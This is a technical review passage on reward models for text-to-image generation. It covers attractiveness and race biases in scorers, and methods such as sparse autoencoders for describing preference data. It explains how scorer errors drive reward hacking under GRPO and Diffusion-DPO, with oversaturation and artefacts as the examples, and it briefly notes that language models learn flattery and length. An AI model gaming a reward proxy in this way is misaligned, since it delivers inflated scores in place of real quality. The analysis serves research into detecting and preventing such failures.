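Researchers can also test directly what affects a reward model's scores. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) used an editing network to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, one at a time, in 100 face photographs, then scored the 16,000 resulting images. Attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute for PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49), another scorer trained on human preferences. For ImageReward it came fourth, at 0.30. "Attractive" is a human judgement that overlaps with youth and face shape, so the finding probably describes a cluster of features.

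They also showed that a developer can correct one criterion without understanding the rest of the scorer. A separate network estimates a face's attractiveness A, and the corrected score is

S′ = S + b_0 · A + b_1

The two constants are fitted to minimise both the information about attractiveness left in the scores and the change to the scores themselves. On images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. A developer could apply it before labelling, or use it to relabel old pairs. The correction requires a detector for the unwanted feature, and a generator tuned on the corrected labels would still need its own test.

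Such audits can easily mislead. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened or darkened the skin in images of faces and changed nothing else. On 54 generated images, the LAION aesthetic predictor strongly favoured darker skin. On 210 photographs of real people, it favoured lighter skin, and the effect was 6.5 times smaller. The score for a real face mostly fell whether Xu lightened or darkened the skin. Mannering and colleagues did check HPSv3 on unedited photographs, where its scores still correlated with attractiveness at 0.35.

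When Abdel Magid and colleagues scored matched images of people who differed mainly in race or gender, HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White subjects highest. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) found gender and ethnicity biases in human preference datasets and in the reward models trained on them.

All these studies test for preferences they already suspect, so they miss any others. *DiT-Reward* (2026) examines the internal features of a scorer built on Stable Diffusion 3.5's network and finds that features from different stages of the network carry complementary information about preferences. This shows where the information is, but not which visual features raise the score.

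A developer can avoid some of this investigation by choosing a scorer designed to be readable. *VisionReward* (2024) has a VLM answer yes-or-no questions about an image, then adds up the answers with weights learned from human preferences. Developers can break the total down by criterion, which is the information the two pairs in the table lacked. *RationalRewards* (2026) trains a model to give written rationales, and on three benchmarks the model predicted preferences better than the open scorers that output only a number. Readability evidently doesn't have to reduce accuracy, though a judge's stated reasons may not be its real ones, as the section on vision-language judges discusses.

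### Describing preferences nobody listed

Some methods can find unsuspected preferences, but the published work covers only text. Most of it uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a short list of active features, many of which people can name. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses them to find the features that raise or lower the scores of a 7-billion-parameter language reward model, and includes a response written by hand to exploit those features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) and *SparseRM* (2025) build the reward model itself on such features.

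Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, apply the idea to whole datasets:

1. They convert both responses of a pair into vectors and subtract one from the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder expresses the difference with about four active features out of 32.
3. A language model looks at pairs where a feature is strong and describes it in words. A second model checks the description on other pairs.
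4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

Across seven datasets, these few features achieved about two thirds of a black-box reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues also used the method to find that on LMArena, where users vote between two chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. After they relabelled the harmful examples, a safety score rose by 37% with no loss in general performance. Developers with opaque labels supposedly can't find and correct the labels behind a fault.

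*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses a text preference dataset into a short list of written principles. It tests the list by measuring how many of the original labels a language model can reconstruct from it.

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent for image reward models or image preference data. Little in Movva and colleagues' procedure is specific to text, since CLIP's encodings could replace the text vectors and a VLM could name the features. But an image version would miss whatever its encodings leave out. After CLIP was fine-tuned on the RichHF ratings, its plausibility scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with people's, compared with 0.69 for the RichHF model. A description built on CLIP might therefore miss many of the malformed hands.

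### Asking the labeller

Ordinary human labels give no more of a reason for a choice than labels from a reward model such as PickScore. Pick-a-Pic, for example, told its users to "Click the image you personally prefer", and a click doesn't explain the preference. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that two options usually differ in many ways at once, and that a standard preference model treats every difference as a plausible cause of the choice. Its example is a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that small classes mattered and that alphabetical order didn't, but the choice alone doesn't rule out either.

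Researchers can ask a person, unlike a reward model, to explain a choice. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) proposes asking people which features decided a comparison and treating the features they leave out as unimportant. If someone chooses between two mushrooms by spiciness and colour, researchers can vary the other features and keep the same label, creating extra training pairs without collecting more labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed people what a model had inferred from each of their choices and let them correct it. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, the corrections improved predictions of later choices.

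Asking people why they prefer an image has limits too. In a study by Mannering and colleagues, 47 participants ranked faces that they believed were all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, even participants told to judge image fidelity ranked the faces they found attractive higher. Presumably few would have given attractiveness as their reason.

Researchers can also only ask labellers for their reasons while they can still reach them. Pick-a-Pic's users were anonymous, so nobody can now ask them why they chose one image over another in 2023. PickScore doesn't output reasons either, but anyone can run it on thousands of altered images and see what changes the score. For an existing dataset, a reward model's labels may therefore be easier to investigate than human ones.

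## How the labeller's errors become reward hacking

A developer could accept opaque labels if the errors in them cancelled out during training. Some kinds of error nearly do, but others push the generator in the same direction across many pairs and lead to reward hacking.

### What selection collects

Suppose each image for a prompt has a true quality, and its score is that quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This hypothetical scorer picks the better of two images 75% of the time, which is within the range of real scorers.

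Now take n images and keep the one with the highest score. Write m_n for the average maximum of n standard normal variables. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's score averages √2 · m_n. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so each makes up half of the winner's lead:

winner's average quality = winner's average error = m_n / √2

| Images per prompt | Winner's quality | Winner's error | Winner's quality with an error-free scorer |
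|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |

The highest-scoring image is better than average, and the scorer overrates it by as much as it beats the average, while the lowest-scoring image is worse than average and underrated.

Quality still rises in every row. The difference between the second column and the last is the quality lost to the errors, and more images per prompt can make up for it. If the errors are also unrelated to anything visible in the images, the winners share no misleading feature for the generator to copy. Such errors act like randomly swapped labels, which slow training without steering it in a wrong direction.

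The scorer's errors have more influence on which image is chosen as the generator improves. If the images for a prompt are all good, their quality varies less, but the scorer's errors may not shrink. With a standard deviation of 0.3 for quality and still 1 for error, the highest-scoring of eight images is on average only 0.12 better than the mean, and the scorer overrates it by an average of 1.36.

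It is unclear whether current generators have reached this stage. *CAST* (2026) compares PickScore with GenEval 2, which checks each part of a prompt separately, on 307,772 images from four strong generators. The generators' average scores range from 0.887 to 0.907 on PickScore and from 0.734 to 0.829 on GenEval 2. Within each generator, the spread of scores is under 5% of the average on PickScore and 18% to 23% on GenEval 2. *CAST* concludes that preference models no longer separate strong generators well. But PickScore's zero point is arbitrary, and moving it would change its percentage spread without changing any preferences. In standard deviations, which don't depend on the zero point, the top and bottom generators are about 0.5 apart on PickScore and 0.6 apart on GenEval 2, so most of the contrast between the two measures disappears.

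### When quality falls

If a few errors are enormous, stricter selection can undo earlier gains in quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold, then raises the threshold. They assumed that error and quality are independent. If the errors have light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare, average quality keeps rising. If the errors have heavy tails, average quality eventually falls back to its level without selection, because an extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error.

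As a crude example, suppose that one image in a thousand in the earlier set-up has a glitch that adds 10 points to its score without changing its quality. The highest-scoring of 100 images is about 1.6 better than average, because few groups of 100 contain a glitch. The highest-scoring of 1,000 is only about 1.0 better, because most groups of that size contain one and the glitched image wins. A glitch this rare would hardly matter among the 8 or 16 candidates typical of labelling, but reinforcement learning scores far more images and would find it.

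Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for the KL penalty on divergence from the reference model. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while barely diverging from the reference model, and be no better than before. They also tested two language reward models on tens of thousands of texts, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. Image scorers such as PickScore compare encodings of fixed length, so their scores have a ceiling and heavy tails are probably not the main danger.

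Independent errors, however large, at worst return quality to its starting level. Quality can fall below that level only if the errors depend on something in the image. Kwa and colleagues themselves think the errors are not independent in practice.

Suppose that raising an image's colour saturation by s changes its quality by s − s²/4 but raises its score by s. People like some extra saturation, so quality rises until s = 2. It then falls, returning to its original level at s = 4 and dropping 3 points below it at s = 6, while the score keeps rising. If a test set of ordinary images contains none beyond s = 2, the scorer will rank every pair correctly, because the more saturated image is always the better one in that range. Its error appears only once training has moved the generator to images outside the tested range.

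The errors that researchers find in reinforcement learning fit this description:

- *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that HPSv2 scores kept rising when training on them, while the images became severely oversaturated and collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward as the scorer, the images drifted towards an unnatural dark style.
- *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), which uses a diffusion model as the scorer, describes a generator that began to add people to scenes whose prompts mentioned none. It also drifted towards anime when the prompt left the style open.

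A scorer biased towards anime or extra people can change what a generator produces long before anyone would call the images worse, because neither feature makes an image bad in itself.

*Pref-GRPO* also offers an explanation for the speed of the collapse. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each image's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When the scores in a group are nearly equal, the division turns tiny gaps, which are mostly error, into large training signals. Of the two reward models, HPSv2 gave closer scores, and training with it collapsed earlier. The binary labels in Diffusion-DPO also magnify small gaps, because they ignore how far apart the two scores are.

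### Training one model on four rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of how different rewards fail, in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates an image token by token as a language model generates text, and so isn't a diffusion model. They used four rewards in separate runs:

- HPS, the scorer trained on human preferences
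- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are there
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, and the researchers tracked eight scores. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but clearly lowered object correctness and prompt match, and the run's scores collapsed soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or on ORM raised the trained score but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of image quality. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains in both aesthetics and accuracy to the prompt. PickScore, VQAScore (which asks a vision-language model whether the image shows what the prompt describes) and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run.

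The scores alone don't justify Hong and colleagues' description of this mismatch as a direct manifestation of reward hacking. An object detector isn't designed to measure beauty, and a developer may want a generator to give up some beauty for correct objects. The images are better evidence of reward hacking. The HPS run produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, and adding the detector didn't fix this. The detector and ORM runs produced plain scenes with the objects in the middle. All four runs produced structural artefacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

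The damage also depended on the strength of the generator. Hong and colleagues tested versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates the images. The overall score weights consistency with the prompt at 0.7, realism at 0.2 and aesthetics at 0.1.

| | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, untuned | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
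| 1B, trained on HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| 1B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
| 7B, untuned | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| 7B, trained on HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| 7B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |

HPS training improved the small model on every criterion, even realism. It improved the large model only in aesthetics and made it worse overall, possibly because the small model's images were so poor that HPS could still distinguish good images from bad ones, while the large model had less to learn from HPS. Two model sizes are too few to establish this, and GPT-4o also makes errors.

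### Scorers that can't see a broken hand

If artefacts appear whichever reward is used, the scorers probably don't penalise them. To check, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair made up of a clean image and one with visible artefacts for the same prompt. They counted how often each scorer gave the clean image the higher score, with ties counting as half.

| Scorer | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
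|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would score within about seven points of 50% in 95% of trials. HPS is therefore indistinguishable from guessing, and the aesthetic predictor is probably worse, so a developer who labels pairs with it may be training the generator to prefer artefacts. MANIQA, a network designed to measure image quality, scored even lower, at 39%. ImageReward's lead over the other preference scorers may come from its annotators, who rated fidelity separately before ranking the images.

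The researchers propose ArtifactReward as a remedy. It prompts Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, with a question about whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the probability of the answer "no" as the score. An automatic procedure improves the question without changing the model's weights. It collects images that the model misjudges, uses a language model to analyse the mistakes and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions that best separate clean images from flawed ones. The final question includes instructions to look for irregular lighting and blending errors and to disregard deliberate surrealism.

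ArtifactReward's 80% accuracy may be inflated. Hong and colleagues tuned the question on about 200 labelled images and tested it on 202 pairs, and they don't state that the two sets are separate. Any overlap would raise ArtifactReward's accuracy but not the other scorers'. The effect is probably modest, because a question of a few sentences can't encode many images, but the size of the gap to ImageReward's 68% is uncertain.

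The training results don't depend on those pairs. When the researchers added ArtifactReward to HPS, realism on WISE rose well above that of the untuned generator at both model sizes, and aesthetics fell somewhat, as one would expect with less garish colour. Realism also improved on EvalAlign, a benchmark that rates how faithful images are to reality. HPS training alone lowered the small model's score from 0.764 to 0.757, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.930.

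### What carries over to fixed pairs

Hong and colleagues' scorers kept rating new images throughout training. Diffusion-DPO uses fixed pairs, so if the generator starts making lurid images midway through training, no high scores reinforce them. A bizarre image that the scorer would wrongly score highly can do harm only if it is already in the dataset.

This restriction is real, but the generator can still learn to produce images unlike those in the dataset. Suppose the winners are on average slightly more saturated than the losers. The Diffusion-DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it sets no limit on saturation. In principle, training can make the generator's images more saturated than any winner.

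*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) raises a sharper version of the same worry for language models. In its example, a dataset compares the same two responses to a prompt twice, and each response wins once. The DPO loss is then at its minimum when the model gives each response a probability of 0.5, but also when it gives all its probability to a third response that appears in neither comparison. The pairs don't determine how much probability goes to responses outside them. In experiments with DPO and two related losses, summaries got worse by GPT-4's judgement as models moved further from the reference model, even though no reward model was used. Rafailov and colleagues also found that weaker models relied on simple features such as length, which for images might correspond to saturation or contrast.

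*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) proves that staying close to the reference model doesn't guarantee protection from reward hacking either, for DPO and several of its variants. The proof uses a model that picks one of three options. Option A is good and appears in most of the data, while option C is poor and appears in a single comparison. If C's true reward is one point below its opponent's, the Bradley-Terry formula still gives C a 27% chance of winning. When C wins, DPO raises its probability, because no other comparison contradicts the result.

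Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case of this kind in which the trained model's average reward has at least a 10% chance of being more than 0.15 below the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1. This holds for any β, so a stronger penalty doesn't prevent it. The set-up keeps the probability of every option between about 0.16 and 0.58, so the model can't have changed much. They call this Type I reward hacking. In Type II, a good option loses its only comparison by chance, and training worsens a model that was already as good as it could be.

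The proof shows that the failure can occur, but not how often. In the proof, the labels come from the true preferences and are wrong only by chance where the data is sparse, whereas a reward model's errors are systematic. But a wrong label has the same effect on the generator whatever its cause. If a reward model misjudges an unusual kind of image that occurs in only a few pairs, nothing in the rest of the data corrects the error. However, a diffusion network uses the same weights for all prompts, so other pairs may offset a single wrong label in a way that isn't possible with the proof's three separate options.

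Some evidence points the other way. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), language models trained by DPO with one particular reward model kept roughly stable scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness, which the paper takes as a sign that no reward hacking occurred. The stable scores rule out a general collapse, but these tests would not detect a model that had learned to flatter or to write at length, which language reward models tend to overrate.

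### Direct evidence from diffusion models

*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a diffusion model trained on fixed pairs picks up the blind spot of the scorer that labelled them. The researchers generated 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts, paired the highest-scoring image with the lowest, and trained Stable Diffusion XL on the pairs with a DPO loss. They did this separately with three labellers: MPS, which predicts overall human preference; VQAScore; and VILA, an aesthetic scorer that ignores the prompt. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the tuned model scored higher than the untuned one, according to each scorer.

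| Labeller of the pairs | Wins by MPS | Wins by VQAScore | Wins by VILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | 58.5 | 49.3 | 61.7 |
| VQAScore | 53.1 | 50.6 | 55.9 |
| VILA | 52.6 | 46.4 | 81.8 |

With VILA as the labeller, the generator won 81.8% of comparisons on VILA's score but less than 50% on prompt match. Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same pattern more mildly, at 70.1% and 48.7%. One example prompt describes a cat on a box that has a drawing of an elephant on it. After tuning on VILA's labels, the generator could render the whole image as a drawing, when only the elephant should be one. It had learned to favour drawings because they scored well in the pairs VILA labelled before training started.

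So a labeller's blind spot can reach the generator even when the pairs are fixed. It is unclear whether the images got worse overall. MPS scored the VILA-tuned generator slightly higher than the untuned one, and no people compared the two. The loss in prompt match is also small compared with the gain in VILA's score. Lee and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of each run by win rate on validation prompts, so they would have discarded any later checkpoints where the problem was worse. Ren and colleagues concede that TailorPO, their method that scores new images during training, may be open to reward hacking if it trains for too long on very simple prompts.

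VQAScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, but in the VQAScore row, training on its labels unexpectedly improved aesthetics while hardly improving VQAScore itself. Training on a labeller's preferences can therefore fail to improve even the quality the labeller measures, perhaps because images from one generator differ more in looks than in how well they follow the prompt.

### The same pairs with two sets of labels

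The cleanest comparison of human and reward-model labels comes from Zhao and colleagues, who trained two Stable Diffusion 1.5 models as baselines for their method, Rich Preference Optimization. Both models used the same training method and the same images from 100,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs, but one used human labels and the other used ImageReward labels, so differences in the results should come from the labels. The scores are averages over 500 test prompts.

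| | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.173 | 20.33 | 0.2622 | 5.949 |
| Human labels | 0.278 | 20.66 | 0.2650 | 6.044 |
| ImageReward labels | 0.391 | 20.45 | 0.2645 | 6.097 |

The choice of labeller clearly affected the generator. ImageReward's labels raised the ImageReward score by 0.218, about twice as much as the human labels did. Even 200,000 human-labelled pairs brought that score only to 0.364.

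Picking up the labeller's preferences does not necessarily harm the generator, though. The generator trained on ImageReward's labels beats the untuned one on all four scores, and beats the one trained on human labels on aesthetics and ImageReward.

The most suspicious difference is in PickScore, which rose by 0.33 with human labels and by only 0.12 with ImageReward's. But Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on the choices of Pick-a-Pic users, who also supplied the human labels, so it is as closely related to those labels as ImageReward's score is to ImageReward's labels. Each run scores higher than the other on the scorer that shares its labels' source, as one would expect if neither set of labels were better. HPSv2 is the closest to a neutral scorer, and the runs' HPSv2 scores differ by 0.0005. With one run for each set of labels and no estimate of the variation between runs, a difference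 that small means little.

The result is still surprising, because the two sets of labels must often disagree. In Ma and colleagues' tests, ImageReward predicted 61% of Pick-a-Pic choices. If the rate is similar here, relabelling reversed nearly four labels in ten. Perhaps the two sets agree on most of the clear-cut pairs, and fine-tuning depends mostly on those. Or both labellers may favour images from the newer generators in the dataset, so that either set of labels would teach Stable Diffusion 1.5 to imitate stronger models.

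Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison with Stable Diffusion XL. Both runs used Pick-a-Pic prompts, but the one with PickScore's labels also used new images, so the comparison isolates the effect of the labels less well. The two runs were nearly equal on PickScore (22.71 with human labels and 22.74 with PickScore's) and equal on MPS. Human labels raised VQAScore, which measures prompt match, from 0.826 to 0.834, while PickScore's labels left it almost unchanged at 0.825. Lamba and colleagues report that the original Diffusion-DPO work also tried AI-generated feedback, with results comparable to those from human preferences.

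This evidence doesn't establish whether labelling fixed pairs with a reward model makes images worse than they were before training, because nearly all the results came from scorers.

### Who judges the result

The selection example shows why the labeller's own score is a poor test of improvement. The best of eight images scores 2.01 above average but is only 1.01 better. If a generator learned to produce such images, the labeller's score would rise by twice the true gain. A second judge would also overstate the gain if its errors were positively correlated with the labeller's. Its score would rise by 1.01 on average if the errors were unrelated, but by 1.51, about 50% too much, if their correlation were 0.5.

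Scorers with independent errors are hard to find. PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor all build on CLIP, and several scorers were trained on overlapping collections of images. Even scorers with different architectures can share errors. *Enhancing Reward Models for High quality Image Generation* (2025) describes a "scoring paradox" on images made from prompts refined by a language model, which appears both in scorers built on CLIP, such as PickScore, and in those built on BLIP, such as ImageReward.

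Even a well-separated scorer can mislead if it measures the same thing as the reward. *GDRO* examines Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, after training on GenEval. User studies confirmed that image quality had dropped, but UnifiedReward's rating for prompt match rose with the degree of hacking because GenEval rewards prompt match.

Three kinds of evidence are stronger than the labeller's score. The best is a blind comparison, in which people choose between two images without knowing which model made which. Lee and colleagues' final method trains on fixed pairs labelled by MPS, VQAScore and VILA together. According to those three scorers, the tuned Stable Diffusion XL beat the untuned version in 61%, 55% and 79% of comparisons respectively. When five crowdworkers per pair chose the better-looking image for 200 prompts, it won 54.5%. Exaggeration by the scorers doesn't explain the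 whole gap, because careless choices pull a human win rate towards 50%, and the researchers calculated the automatic rates differently, by comparing many images with many others. Still, people confirmed that the generator had improved, though the improvement looked much smaller than VILA's score suggested.

Object-level tests such as GenEval are also useful if nobody trained on them. Their errors are narrow and easy to understand. A detector may miss a cup, but it doesn't prefer some colours over others. On GenEval, Lee and colleagues' method raised Stable Diffusion XL's score from 0.55 to 0.59. Counting improved most, from 0.39 to 0.48, while position stayed at 0.15. A test like this can show that the generator follows prompts better, but not that its images look natural.

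The third option is a scorer with different training data and a different architecture, ideally one that measures something the labeller overlooks. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* left PickScore out of the training reward. PickScore rose with the reward at first, then stalled or fell under long training. Such a scorer works best as a warning, because a divergence like this is a reason to stop and look at the images.

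All of these tests usually judge one image or one pair at a time, so they miss a loss of variety. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) finds that tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 with rewards raises scores on HPSv3 and UnifiedReward but makes styles more uniform. Each image's score can be accurate even as the set becomes less varied, so detecting the loss requires comparing many outputs side by side.

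## How training on fixed pairs overfits

A generator can get worse during Diffusion-DPO training even when every label is right, because the loss depends only on the margin. In the background example, errors of 0.90 on the winner and 1.05 on the loser gave a margin of 0.15 and a loss of 0.20. Errors of 1.05 and 1.20 give the same margin and loss, although both are higher than the reference model's 1.00.

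The model gets worse even on the winners it trains on, so strictly speaking this isn't overfitting. But a developer would see the training loss fall while new images stop improving, as with overfitting.

### Why the winner's error rises

When Fu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic for longer, HPSv2 and PickScore scores on test prompts rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and the images became oversaturated and developed texture artefacts. Their standard run makes 2,000 updates with 2,048 pairs each, so it uses each pair more than four times and each prompt about 70 times.

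The winner's error can rise because the same weights produce both predictions. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two errors, meaning the directions in which a change to the weights raises each error fastest. Let λ be the weight on the loser, which is 1 in the ordinary loss, and η the step size. One update changes the network's weights by −η(g_w − λ·g_l). To a first approximation, this changes the winner's error by

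−η(|g_w|² − λ · g_w·g_l)

The first term is the improvement from training on the winner, and the second is the side effect of training against the loser. If the inner product g_w·g_l is zero or negative, the side effect does no harm. If it is positive, the winner's error stays level or falls only when

λ ≤ |g_w|² / (g_w·g_l)

If |g_w|² is 1 and the inner product is 2, the bound is 0.5, so the ordinary weight of 1 is too high. With a step size of 0.05, the winner's error then rises by 0.05. If |g_l|² is 6, the loser's error rises by 0.05 × (6 − 2) = 0.20. A single update therefore produces the errors of 1.05 and 1.20 in the worked case.

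With λ at 0.5, the winner's error stays at 1.00 and the loser's rises to 1.05. The margin is only 0.05 and the loss is 0.47 instead of 0.20, so the safer update looks worse on the training curve.

Fu and colleagues' method, Diffusion-SDPO, reduces the loser's weight at each step to stay within the bound. Computing the gradients for the whole network made a training step 72% slower, so they use the gradients of the errors with respect to the network's output, which take almost no extra time to compute. To allow for the approximation, they multiply the bound by a safety factor of 0.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.4 for Stable Diffusion XL. The table gives average scores on the HPSv2 test prompts.

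| | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, untuned | 20.88 | 26.97 | −0.05 |
| SD 1.5, trained on winners only | 21.68 | 28.38 | 0.66 |
| SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 27.43 | 0.17 |
| SD 1.5, Diffusion-SDPO | 21.74 | 28.27 | 0.62 |
| SDXL, untuned | 22.90 | 29.00 | 0.90 |
| SDXL, trained on winners only | 22.28 | 28.83 | 0.85 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 22.88 | 29.27 | 1.02 |
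| SDXL, Diffusion-SDPO | 23.08 | 29.38 | 1.03 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-SDPO clearly beats Diffusion-DPO, but ordinary fine-tuning on the winners alone does about as well as Diffusion-SDPO. With a safety factor of 0.1, the losers may have little influence, and much of the gain may come from imitating winners made by newer generators. Giving the losers a fixed lower weight, with no gradient calculation, achieved roughly two thirds of the improvement.

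The results on Stable Diffusion XL are better evidence for the safeguard. Imitating the winners lowered all three scores there, while Diffusion-SDPO raised them, though its lead over Diffusion-DPO was small. On Ovis-U1, a larger model that generates and edits images, Diffusion-DPO changed HPSv2 and the benchmarks very little, and Diffusion-SDPO produced modest gains.

People labelled the Pick-a-Pic pairs, so the winner's error can rise even without a reward model. The problem also occurs outside image generation. *PrefPI* (2026) used Diffusion-DPO to train on generated trajectories, and training became much more stable after changes that included a cap on the loser's term.

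### Likelihood displacement

Language models trained with DPO have a closely related problem called likelihood displacement, in which the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response fall. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes how both tend to approach zero.

When training lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, other responses must become more likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible responses, A, B and C, which start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The only training pair prefers B to A. If training lowers A to 0.2 and B to 0.25, the model has learned the preference, but C has risen to 0.55 even though it was not in the training pair.

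Im and colleagues trace the problem to Z(c), the constant that drops out when DPO subtracts one score from the other. Without it, the loss doesn't keep the pair's total probability steady, and in the example that total fell from 0.7 to 0.45. They add a penalty on changes to the total. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, the penalty raised scores by more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of response quality, and by more than 9% on general benchmarks, both relative increases.

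Displacement can occur without conflicting labels. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) produced it in a model with 8 billion parameters by training on a single pair. Several of the studies that *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews attribute it to pairs whose two responses are too similar. This fits the gradient formula, because the gradients of two nearly identical images almost cancel, and the remaining update can raise the winner's error as easily as lower it. Pairs from a single generator may therefore be riskier than pairs from two different ones.

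Displacement doesn't always make outputs worse. Im and colleagues found that a few outlier tokens account for much of the fall in probability, which helps explain why DPO can still improve a language model's answers. In Fu and colleagues' table, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored better after Diffusion-DPO than before it. A rise in the winner's error is a reason to inspect the images, but it doesn't prove that they have got worse.

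### Conflicting pairs and easy pairs

In *ViPO*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) put more of the blame on the data. They argue that in many pairs the winner is better on one criterion and worse on another, like the two pairs with opposite lessons in the section on opacity. When they scored Pick-a-Pic with PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, the aesthetic predictor and CLIP, all five gave the same image the higher score in only 20.79% of pairs.

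That figure probably overstates how often criteria conflict, because scorers also disagree when they make mistakes. If every pair had one image that was better in all respects, and each scorer picked it 73% of the time, independently of the others, all five would agree on only 0.73⁵ + 0.27⁵, or 21%, of pairs, even though no criteria conflicted. Real scorers' errors overlap, which would raise the agreement, so some criteria probably do conflict, but the 20.79% doesn't measure how often.

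Li, Wu and colleagues' remedy, Poly-DPO, adds one term to the loss. Let p be sigmoid(B · margin), the probability that the tuned model's margin implies for the labelled order. The loss becomes

−log p + α(1 − p)

and the strength with which a pair pulls on the generator is proportional to (1 − p)(1 + αp). The table shows this strength for three values of α. Li, Wu and colleagues found 8 the best value for Pick-a-Pic, and −0.5 is only an illustration.

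| The tuned model | p | α = 0 (ordinary DPO) | α = 8 | α = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strongly contradicts the label | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.33 | 0.93 |
| is undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.38 |
| strongly agrees with the label | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.03 |

In ordinary DPO, a pair whose label contradicts the model's ranking counts almost twice as much as one on which the model is undecided, but with α at 8 it counts about half as much. That makes sense for noisy data, where a label that contradicts what the model has learned from other pairs is often wrong. Compared with ordinary DPO, a positive α also gives pairs that the model already confidently ranks as labelled more weight relative to undecided ones, although the paper describes it as playing down both extremes.

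On GenEval, the test of objects, colours and positions, Poly-DPO trained on Pick-a-Pic beat Diffusion-DPO by 6.87 points with Stable Diffusion 1.5 (49.87 against 43.00) and by 2.32 points with Stable Diffusion XL (60.34 against 58.02). The untuned models scored 42.34 and 55.63.

The largest improvements with Stable Diffusion 1.5 were in counting, from 38.75 to 51.25, and colours, from 75.53 to 87.23. The score for attaching the right attribute to the right object rose from 3.75 to 14.00. With Stable Diffusion XL, counting fell slightly. GenEval is a fairly independent test because neither method trained on it. However, the Diffusion-DPO scores come from its released models, so differences in the training set-up may explain some of the gain. Li, Wu and colleagues also varied α within their own set-up on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that α = 8 worked better than α = 0, as measured mainly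 by HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2.

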